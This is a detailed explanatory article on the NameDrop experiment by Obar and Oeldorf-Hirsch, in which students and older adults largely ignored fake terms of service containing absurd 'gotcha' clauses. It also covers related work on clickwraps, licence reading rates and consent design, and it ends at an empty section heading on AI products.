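# The "biggest lie on the internet" study: Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch on ignored terms of service

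## What the study asked and how the fake sign-up worked

In 2016 two communication researchers, Jonathan Obar of York University in Toronto and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch of the University of Connecticut, posted a paper titled *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*. They had asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop and recorded how the students handled its privacy policy and terms of service. Most skipped the privacy policy and barely looked at the terms, which required users to give up their first-born child in exchange for the service. The journal *Information, Communication & Society* published the paper online in 2018 and in print in 2020, so citations dated 2016, 2018 and 2020 all refer to the same experiment.

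### Policies, clicks and consent

A privacy policy states what data a company's service collects, uses and shares. The terms of service are a contract that sets the conditions for using the service, such as what it costs and when the company may close an account. Most people deal with both through a clickwrap, an on-screen prompt that records a click as agreement to a policy, usually without requiring the user to open it. A clickwrap typically has a prominent "join" or "agree" button, with links to the policies above or below it and a statement that clicking means agreeing. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) reproduce examples from TikTok, Pinterest and Instagram in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*.

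In the United States such a click usually makes a contract. Courts tend to find an agreement when the user clicked "I Agree" after a fair chance to review the terms, according to a white paper from the digital-rights group EFF. They generally do not require that the user read the terms, so the terms can bind someone who never opened them.

Privacy regulation relies on the same documents. Under notice and choice, a company discloses its data practices and the individual then decides whether to accept them. The notice requirement comes from the Fair Information Practice Principles, a framework used in privacy law in much of the world. Part of the appeal is that regulators don't have to rule on every data practice, because users decide for themselves when they sign up. But if users accept a policy without opening it, the company gets their consent without having informed them.

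People had doubted this for years before 2016. Jon Leibowitz, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2007 that privacy policies had seemed a good idea at first but that in many cases consumers did not notice, read or understand them. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), the University of Connecticut's account of the NameDrop study, cites the remark. Much of the evidence, though, came from asking people what they did. In a 2004 survey that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, more than 80% of over 2,000 respondents claimed to read policies. Such self-reports can be wrong because people forget what they clicked years ago and know which answer sounds responsible.

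So Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch set out to observe directly how far people ignore both documents while joining a social network, and what they might agree to as a result. In 2011, two other researchers had already put a fake search engine in front of 120 people, none of whom clicked the link to its policy. The new study was aimed at the notice strategy, which Obar told Fortune in July 2016 was "kind of a waste of time", a wonderful place to start but a terrible place to finish.

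### Where the phrase came from

The study's title borrows a slogan that two projects were using in 2012. One was CommonTerms, a Swedish effort run by Pär Lannerö, who analyzed terms of service for common conditions and proposed a standard one-screen preview. He wrote that year that the preview should complement the full agreement and could not replace it. In *CC-inspired projects for Terms of Service and Privacy policies*, a wiki page for the licensing organization Creative Commons, he invited cooperation from everyone fighting the "Biggest lie on the internet", which he identified as "Yes I have read and agree to the terms and conditions". CommonTerms also started a campaign site named after the lie.

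The other project was Terms of Service; Didn't Read (ToS;DR), whose name plays on "too long; didn't read". By its own account, it grew out of conversations at a hacker camp near Berlin in 2011 and began in June 2012, when Hugo Roy started the legal analysis. Its volunteers read policies so that other people don't have to, and the plan was to grade each policy from Class A to Class E. Their version of the slogan used "web" where Lannerö's used "internet". Roy (2014), in *Fixing The Biggest Lie on The Web*, called the slogan a joke about a fundamental issue, how people's rights are governed online. It is unclear which project used the phrase first, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch credit both.

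"Lie" is a slightly odd word for what happens, because although the slogan includes the false statement "I have read", many clickwraps record only agreement and don't mention reading. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch stretch the word to cover these too. In their view, a person who clicks "agree" without opening the links falsely communicates to the company that they have seen and understood the policy.

### Souls and first-born children

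A prank had already tested the slogan. On 1 April 2010, the British video-game retailer GameStation added a clause to its online terms that gave it an option on each customer's immortal soul. Out-Law News' *Nobody reads terms and conditions* (2010) reproduces the clause, which allowed the company to serve notice in "6 (six) foot high letters of fire". Customers who clicked a link to cancel the clause would find a £5 voucher. According to the company, 7,500 people bought something that day and none clicked the link.

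Martin (2010), in *GameStation*, gives a different number, reporting that 12% of customers noticed the clause and took the voucher. This looks like a mix-up, since Out-Law News attributes the 12% to earlier GameStation research on how many customers read terms at all. The software maker PC Pitstop had hidden an offer of money in its license agreement for anyone who wrote in. After four months and 3,000 downloads, somebody did and received $1,000.

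The first-born child made an appearance in London in 2014. For an experiment that F-Secure's *Tainted Love* (2014) describes, investigators working for the Finnish security company put a homemade Wi-Fi hotspot on a table in a café in Canada Square, in the Docklands financial district. Anyone who wanted the free connection had to accept a page of terms. These included what the investigators called the Herod clause, after the biblical king who ordered the killing of infants. In the wording that appears in F-Secure's *Terms of Service* (2014), a short blog post, users gave up their first-born child whenever the company required it. If they produced no children, the company would take their most beloved pet. Six people signed up before the team removed the page after about an hour and a half. The lawyer supervising the exercise, Mark Deem, pointed out that no court would enforce the clause, because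 selling children for free services is contrary to public policy. (The team's more dramatic figure of some 250 devices in 30 minutes comes from a second location, near Parliament, and has nothing to do with the clause.)

These stories don't show how often people miss such clauses. F-Secure doesn't say how many people saw the page in the café and decided against it, so we can't turn the six into a rate. GameStation knew how many customers it had, but it couldn't tell those who read the clause, laughed and carried on to the checkout from those who never saw it. Nobody recorded how long people spent on the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also used an absurd clause, but they put it inside a survey, where they could count everyone who faced it, time them, and ask them about it afterwards.

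### Signing up for NameDrop

The 543 students came from a large communication class at one university in the eastern United States, according to PCWorld's 2016 report on the paper. The researchers told them that their university was working with a new social network called NameDrop and that they would contribute to a "pre-launch evaluation", which required them to join the site first. The evaluation was a pretext for studying the sign-up.

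The cover story probably had opposing effects on how closely students looked at the site. Believing they were reviewing it gave them some reason to look more closely than usual. But they also had reason to trust it, since their own university had vouched for it, and they had not sought out the network because they wanted to join.

The best source for the details of each screen is Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's 2022 paper, which summarizes the undergraduate study and describes a repeat with adults aged 50 and over that used the same design. Participants first saw an image of NameDrop's front page, which the researchers had designed to look like a competitor of LinkedIn. The students' version showed photographs of younger people. In the repeat, the image did not respond to clicks, and participants used ordinary survey buttons underneath it. The introductory text in the repeat also said that participants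 could have their accounts deleted after the review, which lowers the stakes a little.

Each participant could then open the privacy policy or join at once, accepting the policy without seeing it. In the undergraduate study, the second option was NameDrop's clickwrap, called quick join. In the repeat, it was labeled "Sign Up!" and followed by a note that clicking meant agreeing to the privacy policy.

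Quick join let students skip only the privacy policy. All 543 students were then shown the terms of service, which had no shortcut, whether or not they had opened the privacy policy. The researchers could therefore see whether students would open the privacy policy at all, and what they did with the terms once that document was already open. Retellings that say the students "skipped the terms" can obscure this difference.

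Students could accept or decline each text they opened. In the repeat study, participants had to choose one of two buttons at the bottom of the page, "I AGREE" or "I DO NOT AGREE", to move on. The survey continued whichever they chose. Refusing a real network's terms normally ends the sign-up, so refusing NameDrop's had less serious consequences, although participants could not have known that in advance.

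In the repeat, the survey software, Qualtrics, logged how many seconds each participant spent on each policy page. This can overstate reading time, because the timer keeps running while a participant looks at a phone.

After the policies, participants answered an open question. In the repeat study, it asked them to describe any concerns they had with NameDrop's terms of service or privacy policy, and the students' comments served the same purpose. The researchers used these answers to judge who had noticed the planted clauses, so they couldn't distinguish a student who noticed a clause but didn't mention it from one who missed it.

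### The two texts and their gotcha clauses

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch adapted LinkedIn's policies, which kept the length and tone realistic. The privacy policy came to 7,977 words and the terms of service to 4,316. Naked Security's *Users sign away their firstborns on fake social network* and IBTimes UK both took these figures from the paper. At 250 words a minute, the slower of the two adult reading speeds the researchers assumed, the privacy policy would take about 32 minutes to read and the terms of service about 17.

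They inserted two gotcha clauses, alarming provisions meant to test whether anyone would object, into this text. The first let NameDrop share any data it collected with third parties, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. According to UConn Today's paraphrase, the sharing could affect a user's future employment, ability to get a bank loan and entrance into a university. A similar clause that the researchers wrote for the repeat added insurance, international travel and the criminal justice system to the possible consequences, and disclaimed NameDrop's liability for any decision that followed.

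The second clause was about payment. The law professor Jeff Sovern quoted it in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, which he posted on a consumer-law blog soon after the paper appeared. As he quotes it, all users agreed to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network, in addition to any money they might owe. For users without children, the agreement would stay enforceable until 2050. Any child handed over became the network's property, with "No exceptions".

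Students' acceptance of the NSA clause is poor evidence that they didn't read it. PCWorld observed that the clause was not far from language in real agreements, and quoted Twitter's terms of the time, which allowed the company to disclose information to satisfy a governmental request. A student could read the clause carefully, decide that every network does this, and agree. The first-born clause is much harder to accept in earnest, so not mentioning it is a better sign of not reading, though still an imperfect one. A careful reader might take it for a joke, or know that no court would enforce it, and click anyway.

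The data-sharing clause and the first-born child clause were both in the terms of service. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch list them in their abstract as "TOS 'gotcha clauses'". They wrote again in 2022 that they had added both to the terms, and PCWorld reported the same in 2016. Some coverage is less precise. Naked Security, for example, placed a gotcha clause in the privacy policy. The repeat study adds to the confusion because the researchers moved the data-sharing clause into the privacy policy for that version, and replaced the first-born child in the terms with one of the user's kidneys.

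The location of the clauses affects how to read the results, because every student reached the page that contained both and could refuse. If the NSA clause had been in the students' privacy policy, quick join alone would explain most of the failures to notice it, since students who chose that option never opened the policy.

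## What the participants did and what the numbers show

Of the 543 students, 399 chose quick join and so accepted NameDrop's privacy policy without seeing it. That count comes from Naked Security and matches the 74% in the published abstract. The other 144 opened the policy. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that these students spent an average of 73 seconds on it, and that all 543 averaged 51 seconds on the terms of service. Nearly everyone agreed to both documents.

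| | Privacy policy | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the text | 144 | 543 |
| Length | 7,977 words | 4,316 words |
| Time needed at 250–280 words a minute | 29–32 minutes | 15–17 minutes |
| Mean time spent | 73 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Median time spent | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Spent less than a minute | 80% | 87% |
| Accepted | 97% | 93% |

The medians come from Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's 2022 summary of the study. The summary gives a mean of 76 seconds for the privacy policy, while the abstract gives 73. They don't explain the change, but three seconds hardly matters for a document that takes half an hour to read. The percentages of participants who spent under a minute come from IBTimes UK, although UConn Today gives 86% for the terms. The 80% for the privacy policy must refer only to the 144 students who opened it. If it also included those who skipped the policy,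 most of the 144 would have spent over a minute on it, which is impossible with a median of 14 seconds.

Some coverage mixed up the two groups. Consumerist's *Study* (2016) reported that 399 students skipped all the fine print and that the 51-second average described the remaining 144. The abstract of the 2016 working paper made this mistake easy because it gave both averages "for readers". The published abstract makes clear that the 51-second average includes people who had skipped the privacy policy.

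### How much they could have read

At the researchers' assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, students would have read about 210 of the 4,316 words in the terms, or 5%, in 51 seconds. To finish in that time, a student would have had to read about 5,000 words a minute.

The figure of 210 words is too high for a typical student, because a few people who stayed for several minutes pull up the mean. Half of the students spent 14 seconds or less on the terms, enough time to read about 58 words. The exact reading speed makes little difference. In their 2022 paper, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a meta-analysis of 190 studies that supports a range of 175 to 300 words a minute for nonfiction, and even at 300 words a minute, a student could read only 70 words in 14 seconds.

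Almost nobody read the document. According to IBTimes UK, 97% spent less than five minutes on the terms, and five minutes is enough for less than a third of the text. About 16 students stayed longer. A student could have scrolled down and happened to stop at the payment clause, so we can't tell from reading times whether any particular person missed it.

### Who refused

The 97% who accepted the privacy policy presumably include the students who used quick join, since the researchers counted acceptance that way in the repeat study. If so, about 16 students refused the policy, or about 11% of the 144 who had opened it.

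About 38 students, or 7%, refused the terms. On average, they had spent 90 seconds longer on them than the students who accepted. Given the overall mean of 51 seconds, those who refused must have averaged about 135 seconds and those who accepted about 45. At an ordinary reading speed, a person could read roughly an eighth of the terms in 135 seconds. Students who refused the privacy policy had spent an average of 30 seconds longer on it than those who accepted it.

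Reading may make people refuse, but a wary person might both read for longer and be more inclined to refuse, whatever the text says. The difference also didn't recur when the researchers repeated the study with older adults.

The 93% acceptance rate conflicts with what people wrote about the study in 2016. Sovern wrote that "every single one of the students signed up", including nine who had expressed concern about the child clause. CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children* and the Ars Technica story excerpted in Slashdot's *TOS Agreements Require Giving Up First Born* also reported that the students who read the clauses joined anyway. All three described the working paper, whose abstract gave no acceptance rates. The 97% and 93% figures appear in the abstract of the version published in 2018.

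The two claims may describe different things. If students who refused the terms could continue the survey, as participants could in the repeat study, all 543 could have completed the sign-up exercise even though about 38 refused. This is only a guess, and the researchers may instead have analyzed the refusals later. The published 93% is the better figure to cite.

### Where the 98% comes from

The study's best-known result is that 98% of the students missed the gotcha clauses. The researchers inferred this from the answers to their open question about concerns and did not measure it directly. According to UConn Today, nine students mentioned the child clause and eleven raised concerns about data sharing, but only one of those eleven named the NSA.

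Nine students are 1.7% of the sample and eleven are 2%, so the 98% figure applies to each clause separately. The share who mentioned neither clause would be about 96% if no student mentioned both, and higher if some did.

The bigger problem is that some students may have noticed a clause without mentioning it. About 38 students refused the terms, but at most 20 mentioned either clause, so at least 18 refused without mentioning one. Some of these students may have spotted a clause and thought that refusing was a sufficient answer. Others may have disliked something else in the document, or the idea of joining.

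The count of eleven could also be too high, because someone can worry about data sharing on any social network without having noticed NameDrop's clause about it.

UConn Today says that 98% *agreed* to both clauses without raising concerns, which can't be right if only 93% accepted the terms. In an article for the blog ProMarket, Obar reports separately that 93% accepted the terms and that 98% "failed to identify the clause". This wording is still a little stronger than the evidence, and "did not mention" would be safer.

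Still, the reading times make it very likely that most students missed the clauses. Only about 70 of the 543 spent a minute or more on the terms. Even if all of them saw the child clause, about 87% of the sample would have missed it, apart from a few who might have caught it while scrolling. The true figure is probably a bit lower than 98%, but not by enough to change the basic result.

### Why they skipped

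The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. One was a regression analysis, which estimates how an outcome varies with one or more other factors. Students who reported more information overload, the sense of having more to read than one can deal with, tended to report reading terms of service less, both at sign-up and when the terms changed, and reading privacy policies less when those changed. These associations were statistically significant, which means they are unlikely to be due to chance but not necessarily large.

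NameDrop never changed its policies during the experiment, so at least two of these outcomes must describe students' general habits rather than what they did on the site. The list also leaves out reading a privacy policy at sign-up, the behavior that quick join tested. A regression like this can't establish Naked Security's claim that overload caused the students' behavior. Feeling overwhelmed may put people off reading policies, or people who never read them may call them overwhelming because that is a respectable excuse.

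The other source was what students wrote. Many saw the policies as a nuisance, and one complained of "a massive amount of boring pages about privacy and security" on the way to something more interesting. In the working paper that Obar submitted to Canada's privacy commissioner in October 2016, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who likened dealing with policies to getting homework, and add that people who go on a social network may well be there to escape their homework. Another student wanted to sign up as quickly as possible because friends were already using the site. Friends can't have been using NameDrop already, so this comment also seems to be about social networks in general.

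Students also mentioned habit. One told the researchers that not reading felt like "a cultural norm", and another admitted to joining this way "without even realizing it". Obar draws on 513 written responses, collected in the fall of 2015, in which students also described the page layout. They found the "Join" button prominent and the policy links small, and one assumed from the small print that the policies weren't important. Students liked that clickwraps were quick and convenient.

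These explanations would call for different remedies. If overload were the only cause, much shorter policies should get more people to read them, but a student who regards any policy as an obstacle might skip a short one too. Obar told the privacy commissioner that the problem went beyond the length, number and complexity of policies, and that people's attitudes to them would also have to change. The students' comments fit that view, although they have the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

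### What the design can't show

The researchers gave every student the same quick-join option instead of randomly assigning some to a version without it, so we can't tell how many of the 399 skipped the privacy policy because the button made it easy. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch do make a causal argument in a companion paper on clickwraps, also from 2018. As Obar summarizes it, clickwraps hurry users toward the parts of a site that make money and train them to ignore policies. The comments about tiny links make this plausible, but only a comparison between designs could test it.

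Quick join may not have been the main obstacle to reading. The terms of service had no such shortcut, and half of the students still got through them in 14 seconds. Without quick join, 399 more students would have seen the privacy policy, but most of them might have scrolled straight to the bottom.

The sample came from one large class at one university, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other people. UConn Today pointed out that these were communication students, who might be expected to know more about online media than most. A similar share of the older adults in the repeat study skipped the privacy policy, so the result is less likely to be limited to students.

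Trust is a more serious problem, because the students believed their own university was working with NameDrop. In their 2022 paper, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch discuss a version of this problem: participants in the repeat knew they were in an academic study, and trust in the university or in research may have made them more willing to accept the policies. They respond that trust also plays a part in real sign-ups, for example when a friend recommends a service, and that universities often ask people to accept email and course software that threaten their privacy. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment's realism, but it also means the results apply best to services recommended by someone the user trusts, and less well to unfamiliar sites that people find alone.

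The students also had little at stake, though many real sign-ups are about as casual. They were reviewing a site that held none of their money or contacts, and they might have been more careful with a bank. But they had no particular wish to join NameDrop either, and students gave eagerness to join as one reason for skipping policies. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

### The clause no court would enforce

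One objection to the child clause is that ignoring it does no harm, because no court would make anyone hand over a child. The objection also applies to less absurd terms. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts terms of service, writes in *Let's Not All Read Terms of Service* (2020) that American courts "frequently concoct ways to avoid enforcing terms that seem to overreach". Mitchell adds that in many of the important clickwrap decisions, courts refused to let a website force its users into arbitration, a private alternative to the courts. If judges will throw out the worst clauses, users have less reason to look for them.

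Responding to the news about NameDrop, an anonymous Slashdot commenter who claimed to be a lawyer went further. The commenter read terms of service for clients but never when signing up for free services, because an individual can't negotiate them. The commenter argued that reading an enforceable clause won't get it removed, and that a user can deal with an unenforceable one in the unlikely event that it comes up. The commenter's credentials can't be checked, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

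Obar concedes that NameDrop could probably never have accepted children as payment. But in their 2022 paper, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch argue that if people will agree to something as extreme as the kidney clause in the repeat study, they could also agree to many harmful terms that are legal.

This is a good answer to the claim that ignoring terms is harmless. A student who leaves the page after 14 seconds hasn't worked out which clauses a court would enforce, and would accept a binding and harmful one just as quickly. NameDrop's data-sharing clause may have been one, since it resembled language in real agreements. However, the experiment didn't measure how much harm such terms do, and the authors' answer doesn't address the commenter's point about negotiation. Someone who finds a harmful but lawful term can only accept it or go elsewhere, and for a free account it may be sensible not to read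 for 17 minutes looking for one. This is a fair defense of the students, but not of notice and choice, under which their click counts as a decision about terms they hadn't read.

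## Later tests of reading and of the "I agree" button

In June 2017 Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, and they published the results in 2022. The survey company Qualtrics recruited and paid the participants. Older people seemed more likely than students to take the policies seriously. In surveys they said they worried about online privacy, and in a 2019 Pew Research Center report, 65% of people over 50 claimed to read privacy policies.

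On NameDrop, 388 of the 500 (77.6%) used the clickwrap and never saw the privacy policy, slightly more than the 74% of students. The other 112 spent a median of 24 seconds on it. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent a median of 32 seconds on them, about twice as long as the students. At 250 words a minute, a person could read only about 130 of the 4,741 words in that time. Thirty-seven people (7.4%) spent five minutes or more on them.

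### Refusing without reading

The payment clause now required users to give up a kidney. Surgeons would remove it within six months of sign-up, at the user's expense. Users who could not spare a kidney would give up a hand, leg, eyeball or other body part instead. The terms were accepted by 417 people (83.4%), and only four mentioned the clause when the researchers asked about concerns.

The privacy policy also had a new clause that let NameDrop record from a user's camera or microphone without further notice. One person mentioned it, and nobody mentioned the NSA. More than three-quarters of the sample had skipped the policy, so these two counts add little to the clickwrap figure.

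Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch conclude that the other 496 people probably didn't notice the kidney clause. Silence about the clause is weaker evidence for this than it was among the students, because 83 people refused the terms and at least 79 of them didn't mention a kidney.

Students who refused the terms had spent longer on them than students who accepted, but among the older adults there was no significant difference, so most of the 83 were probably not reacting to the clause. They may have distrusted an unfamiliar site, or long contracts in general. In their comments, 39 participants complained about the length of the policies and 43 raised privacy or the handling of data. Opening the privacy policy may itself have been a sign of suspicion, since 43 of the 112 older adults who opened it (38%) then refused it, compared with roughly 11% of the students who opened theirs.

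### Claimed and measured reading times

The same survey included questions about real services. Participants claimed to have spent an average of more than 16 minutes reading the privacy policy when they joined Facebook or Instagram, and around 15 minutes for Twitter and YouTube. They claimed 12 to 13 minutes for terms of service. The people who opened NameDrop's privacy policy averaged 70 seconds on it. Counting the 388 who skipped it as zero lowers the average for the whole sample to about 16 seconds.

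The reading times that participants claimed are probably wrong. Some may have read Facebook's policy more carefully than that of a site they were reviewing for a survey, but they would have needed to be at least ten times as careful for both figures to be right. Several participants wrote that people "should" read policies, and one admitted, "I know I should (read) but sometimes I'm too busy, or just lazy".

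Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch treat the difference between claimed and actual reading times as an example of the privacy paradox, the gap between the concern people express about privacy and what they do. This stretches the term a little, because someone who claims to read for 16 minutes but spends 16 seconds has misreported their behavior, which doesn't tell us how much they care about privacy.

Their other example is weaker. It compares the about 48% of participants who said they often or sometimes click "join" without reading the terms of service with the 77.6% who used NameDrop's clickwrap. The question was about habits across many sites, and a person who only sometimes skips the text could have done so this time. It was also about terms of service, while the clickwrap let participants skip the privacy policy.

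Researchers disagree about how real the paradox is, even in its stricter sense. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, which found that people with greater privacy concerns do use online services less, share less and protect themselves more. The "privacy calculus" account holds that people weigh the benefits of a service against the information they give up. In this view, a worried person who joins anyway has decided the trade is worth it and isn't being inconsistent. Other researchers describe resignation, in which people who feel they have no control over their data see little point in spending half an hour reading about it.

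Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch suspect that people do want privacy and that long, complicated policies are a poor way to provide it. Any of these accounts would fit the NameDrop results, so we can't infer from the 388 clicks that these people didn't care what happened to their data.

### Software shoppers and the informed minority

Both NameDrop studies took place inside a survey, which might have changed how careful people were. Browsing records avoid this problem. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and checked whether they opened the end-user license agreement, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with a program. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers did.

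The count was generous because it treated a one-second visit as reading. In a 2009 working paper with a somewhat smaller sample, the three researchers tried several definitions of a shopper, from anyone who viewed two pages to people who had started to pay. The highest reading rate they found among retail shoppers was 0.17%. At software retailers, the few people who opened a license stayed for a median of 29 seconds, although the average license takes eight to ten minutes to read.

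On NameDrop, by contrast, about a quarter of participants opened the privacy policy. The UK's Behavioural Insights Team, which reviewed earlier research for a 2019 government report, gives a range from under 1% to roughly 20%. The NameDrop figure is high probably because the researchers offered the policy as one of two choices, to people who thought they were evaluating the site. A link at the bottom of a shop's page is much easier to overlook. If so, the NameDrop studies overstate how often people open policies in ordinary life.

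Bakos and colleagues collected these records to test an economic theory. Few dispute that most buyers don't read contracts, but in 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that this need not lead to bad terms. Sellers usually can't tell which customers read the terms, so they have to offer everyone the same contract. If enough customers read it and would go elsewhere over bad terms, a seller does better by offering good terms to all, and this informed minority protects the customers who don't read.

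Opponents of regulation have relied on this argument, and judges have reasoned similarly. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a license that the buyer could see only after purchase. Judge Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors, rather than judges' revision of contracts, protects consumers.

The theory works only if the minority is large enough. Suppose that a program sells for $50, that better terms would cost the seller $10 a copy, and that 1,000 people want to buy it. With the better terms, the seller keeps $40,000. With worse terms, the seller saves the $10 a copy but loses every customer who reads the contract and objects. If two customers do, the seller sells 998 copies and keeps $49,900. The better terms earn the seller more only if more than 200 of the 1,000 customers would read the contract and object.

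In general, if other costs are negligible and every reader refuses to buy on bad terms, the share of shoppers who read must exceed *c*/*p* for sellers to gain by offering good terms, where *c* is the extra cost of those terms and *p* is the price. To estimate *c*, Bakos and colleagues used what software companies charged for a year of maintenance and support, one of the more valuable things a license can promise. This was typically 25% to 30% of the product's price. After allowing for the sellers' profit, they estimated the cost at about 20% of the price, so about a fifth of shoppers would have to read the terms. The share they observed was about 0.1%, roughly 1/200 of what was needed.

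A minority this small could still get a seller to offer a term that costs it almost nothing. Bakos and colleagues concede that a fairer clause on settling disputes might cost that little, but they doubt a company would rewrite the clause to keep one customer in a thousand. They also checked whether shoppers were learning about licenses indirectly, from consumer sites and technology news. In 148,552 browsing sessions, they found three people who had looked at such information, one of whom had opened a page about a mock license.

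The older adults who turned down NameDrop's terms wouldn't be enough to support the theory, even though 17% is close to the fifth it requires. A refusal gives a company a reason to improve its terms only if better terms would have changed the customer's mind. These people spent no longer on the text than anyone else, so there is little sign that its content mattered to them.

These findings count against one defense of unread contracts, that other customers are reading them, at least for software sold online in 2007, when the researchers collected their data. They don't prove that the contracts are unfair, because companies may behave well out of fear of lawsuits or to protect their reputation. Shoppers may be relying on reputation too, since they were more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of free programs, where they had more reason for suspicion. In an earlier study of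 647 software licenses, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all favored the seller more than the law's default rules do, though not all went as far as the law allows.

### The case against the button

Obar considers clickwraps a primary reason why people ignore policies, according to York University's news site YFile. In *The Clickwrap* (2018), he and Oeldorf-Hirsch claim that the "I agree" button serves a "political economic function", meaning that it helps companies make money by keeping users away from certain information.

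They borrow from *Manufacturing Consent*, a 1988 book in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that television advertisers avoid serious or disturbing programs because these spoil the audience's "buying mood". A privacy policy could spoil the mood of someone joining a social network. Obar points out that it may also give users who want to object contact details for a privacy officer or an ombudsman, the names of the laws that apply, and links to settings for opting out. The clickwrap moves users past the policy to the parts of the service that earn money from advertising and data.

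Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch argue that enough sign-ups of this kind train users to stop thinking about policies at all. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process called consent fatigue, in which frequent and complicated requests make people less and less sensitive to them.

Some of the students who commented on NameDrop's sign-up page suspected deliberate concealment. "They keep it private so you don't think about it", one wrote. Companies also have a more ordinary reason to keep a sign-up short, since they may lose some impatient customers with each additional step. The effect on users could be the same either way, so the argument doesn't really depend on companies hiding anything.

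The design is common. *The Clickwrap as Platform Governance* (Obar and Magalashvili, 2021) examined 50 clickwraps from social media, online shops and businesses with physical stores. All 50 had a colorful button for accepting, and none had one for opening the policies, which were almost always behind a plain link. In 49, the link's text was smaller than the button's. The button was usually labeled something like "Sign Up" or "Create an Account", with no mention of consent. Only 13 had a separate checkbox for agreeing.

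Obar and Magalashvili call these designs manipulative. Their counts show that companies make joining far more prominent than reading the policies. But the researchers didn't observe any users, so the study can't show how many people would have read the policies if the pages had been designed differently.

### What happens when the design changes

Some lawyers had hoped that clickwraps would make people read more. In 2009 the American Law Institute, which drafts influential statements of US law, recommended them for software sold online. It preferred them to browsewraps, contracts that a website links to without asking anyone to agree. The drafters thought that having to click "I agree" would draw attention to the terms.

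Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011) tested this with the 2007 browsing records, this time including companies that required a click. The table compares browsewraps with clickwraps that put a link to the license next to the "I agree" prompt.

| Visits counted | Opened a clickwrap license | Opened a browsewrap license |
|---|---|---|
| At least two pages viewed | 8 of 11,184 (0.07%) | 40 of 120,545 (0.03%) |
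| At least five pages viewed | 7 of 4,513 (0.16%) | 37 of 67,769 (0.05%) |
| Checkout started | 2 of 381 (0.52%) | 4 of 4,485 (0.09%) |

The bottom row matters most because those 381 shoppers had reached the point where they had to agree to the license, and 379 of them didn't look at it. Clickwraps raised the share of readers by an average of 0.36 percentage points across these and three similar estimates, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. This gain disappeared or became statistically insignificant once Marotta-Wurgler accounted for differences between the companies, products and shoppers.

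Marotta-Wurgler's later paper, *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), supports the same conclusion. (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite Chen as a second author, but the publisher lists only Marotta-Wurgler.) Marotta-Wurgler found that making a license more prominent had little effect on how many people read it, and that those who did open a license were just as likely to buy the product when its terms were one-sided.

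These results show that a clickwrap doesn't solve the problem of people not reading. They leave open whether it does harm, because the comparison was with a browsewrap, which is even easier to ignore. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch object that the clickwrap keeps the text itself off the screen. To test whether this matters, researchers have to compare a link with a policy that people see automatically.

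In a 2013 experiment, published in 2016 and summarized by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, Steinfeld used eye tracking to study whether people read a policy before agreeing to it. One group had a checkbox for agreeing and a link to the policy, and almost 80% of its 64 members ticked the box without opening the link. The other group saw the policy on the screen, above the rest of the task, and spent close to a minute looking at it.

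This is the best evidence that the button matters, but Steinfeld's policy was only 451 words long. At 250 words a minute, people could have read more than half of it in the time they spent on it. The students who saw NameDrop's terms, which also appeared automatically, spent a similar time on average, 51 seconds, on a text almost ten times as long.

Three companies in Marotta-Wurgler's records also displayed the whole license in a box at checkout. The average license was about 2,300 words long, but shoppers spent a median of 65 seconds on that page, where they also had to enter personal and payment details. People evidently don't read a long contract just because it is on the screen. Removing the clickwrap would probably make a real difference only if the policy were short.

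### Shorter policies and other layouts

An experiment by Meier, Schäwel and Krämer, reported by Möller, Nowak and colleagues (2020) in *The Politics of Privacy*, supports the case for shorter texts. People who received a shorter privacy policy spent less time on it in total but learned more about its content. The benefit was indirect, as they spent more time on each word, which was associated with learning more. However, a short policy has to leave things out, so readers may understand it well and still not know about a practice that only the full version describes.

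Rearranging a policy without shortening it seems to do less. For *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) wrote a policy of about 2,000 words, based on those of four social media platforms, and showed it to 48 people after a mock sign-up. One group saw ordinary scrolling text, another saw only section titles that expanded when clicked, and a third saw the same titles with a one-sentence summary under each. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and a quiz afterwards tested what they had learned.

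The layouts changed how people moved through the text but made no significant difference to their quiz scores. Those with scrolling text mostly started at the top and lost interest further down, while those with bare titles jumped around and skipped the most. Participants answered 63% of the questions correctly, but this may overstate how well they read, because they did best on personalized advertising (87.5%), which anyone who uses social media could guess at. They did much worse on two-factor authentication (27.1%).

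People who looked at the text for longer tended to give more correct answers, whatever the layout. Reading longer may have helped, or the more interested participants may have both read longer and remembered more. Participants were poor judges of their own effort. All three groups rated their carefulness at about 5 out of 10, although their eye movements differed considerably.

Participants also found the bare titles the most satisfying, even though they skipped so much. A company that chose its consent screen by asking users which they liked could easily pick a design that left them no better informed. But with only 15 to 17 people per layout, Xiao and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement in understanding.

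## How the study is used in arguments about consent to AI products

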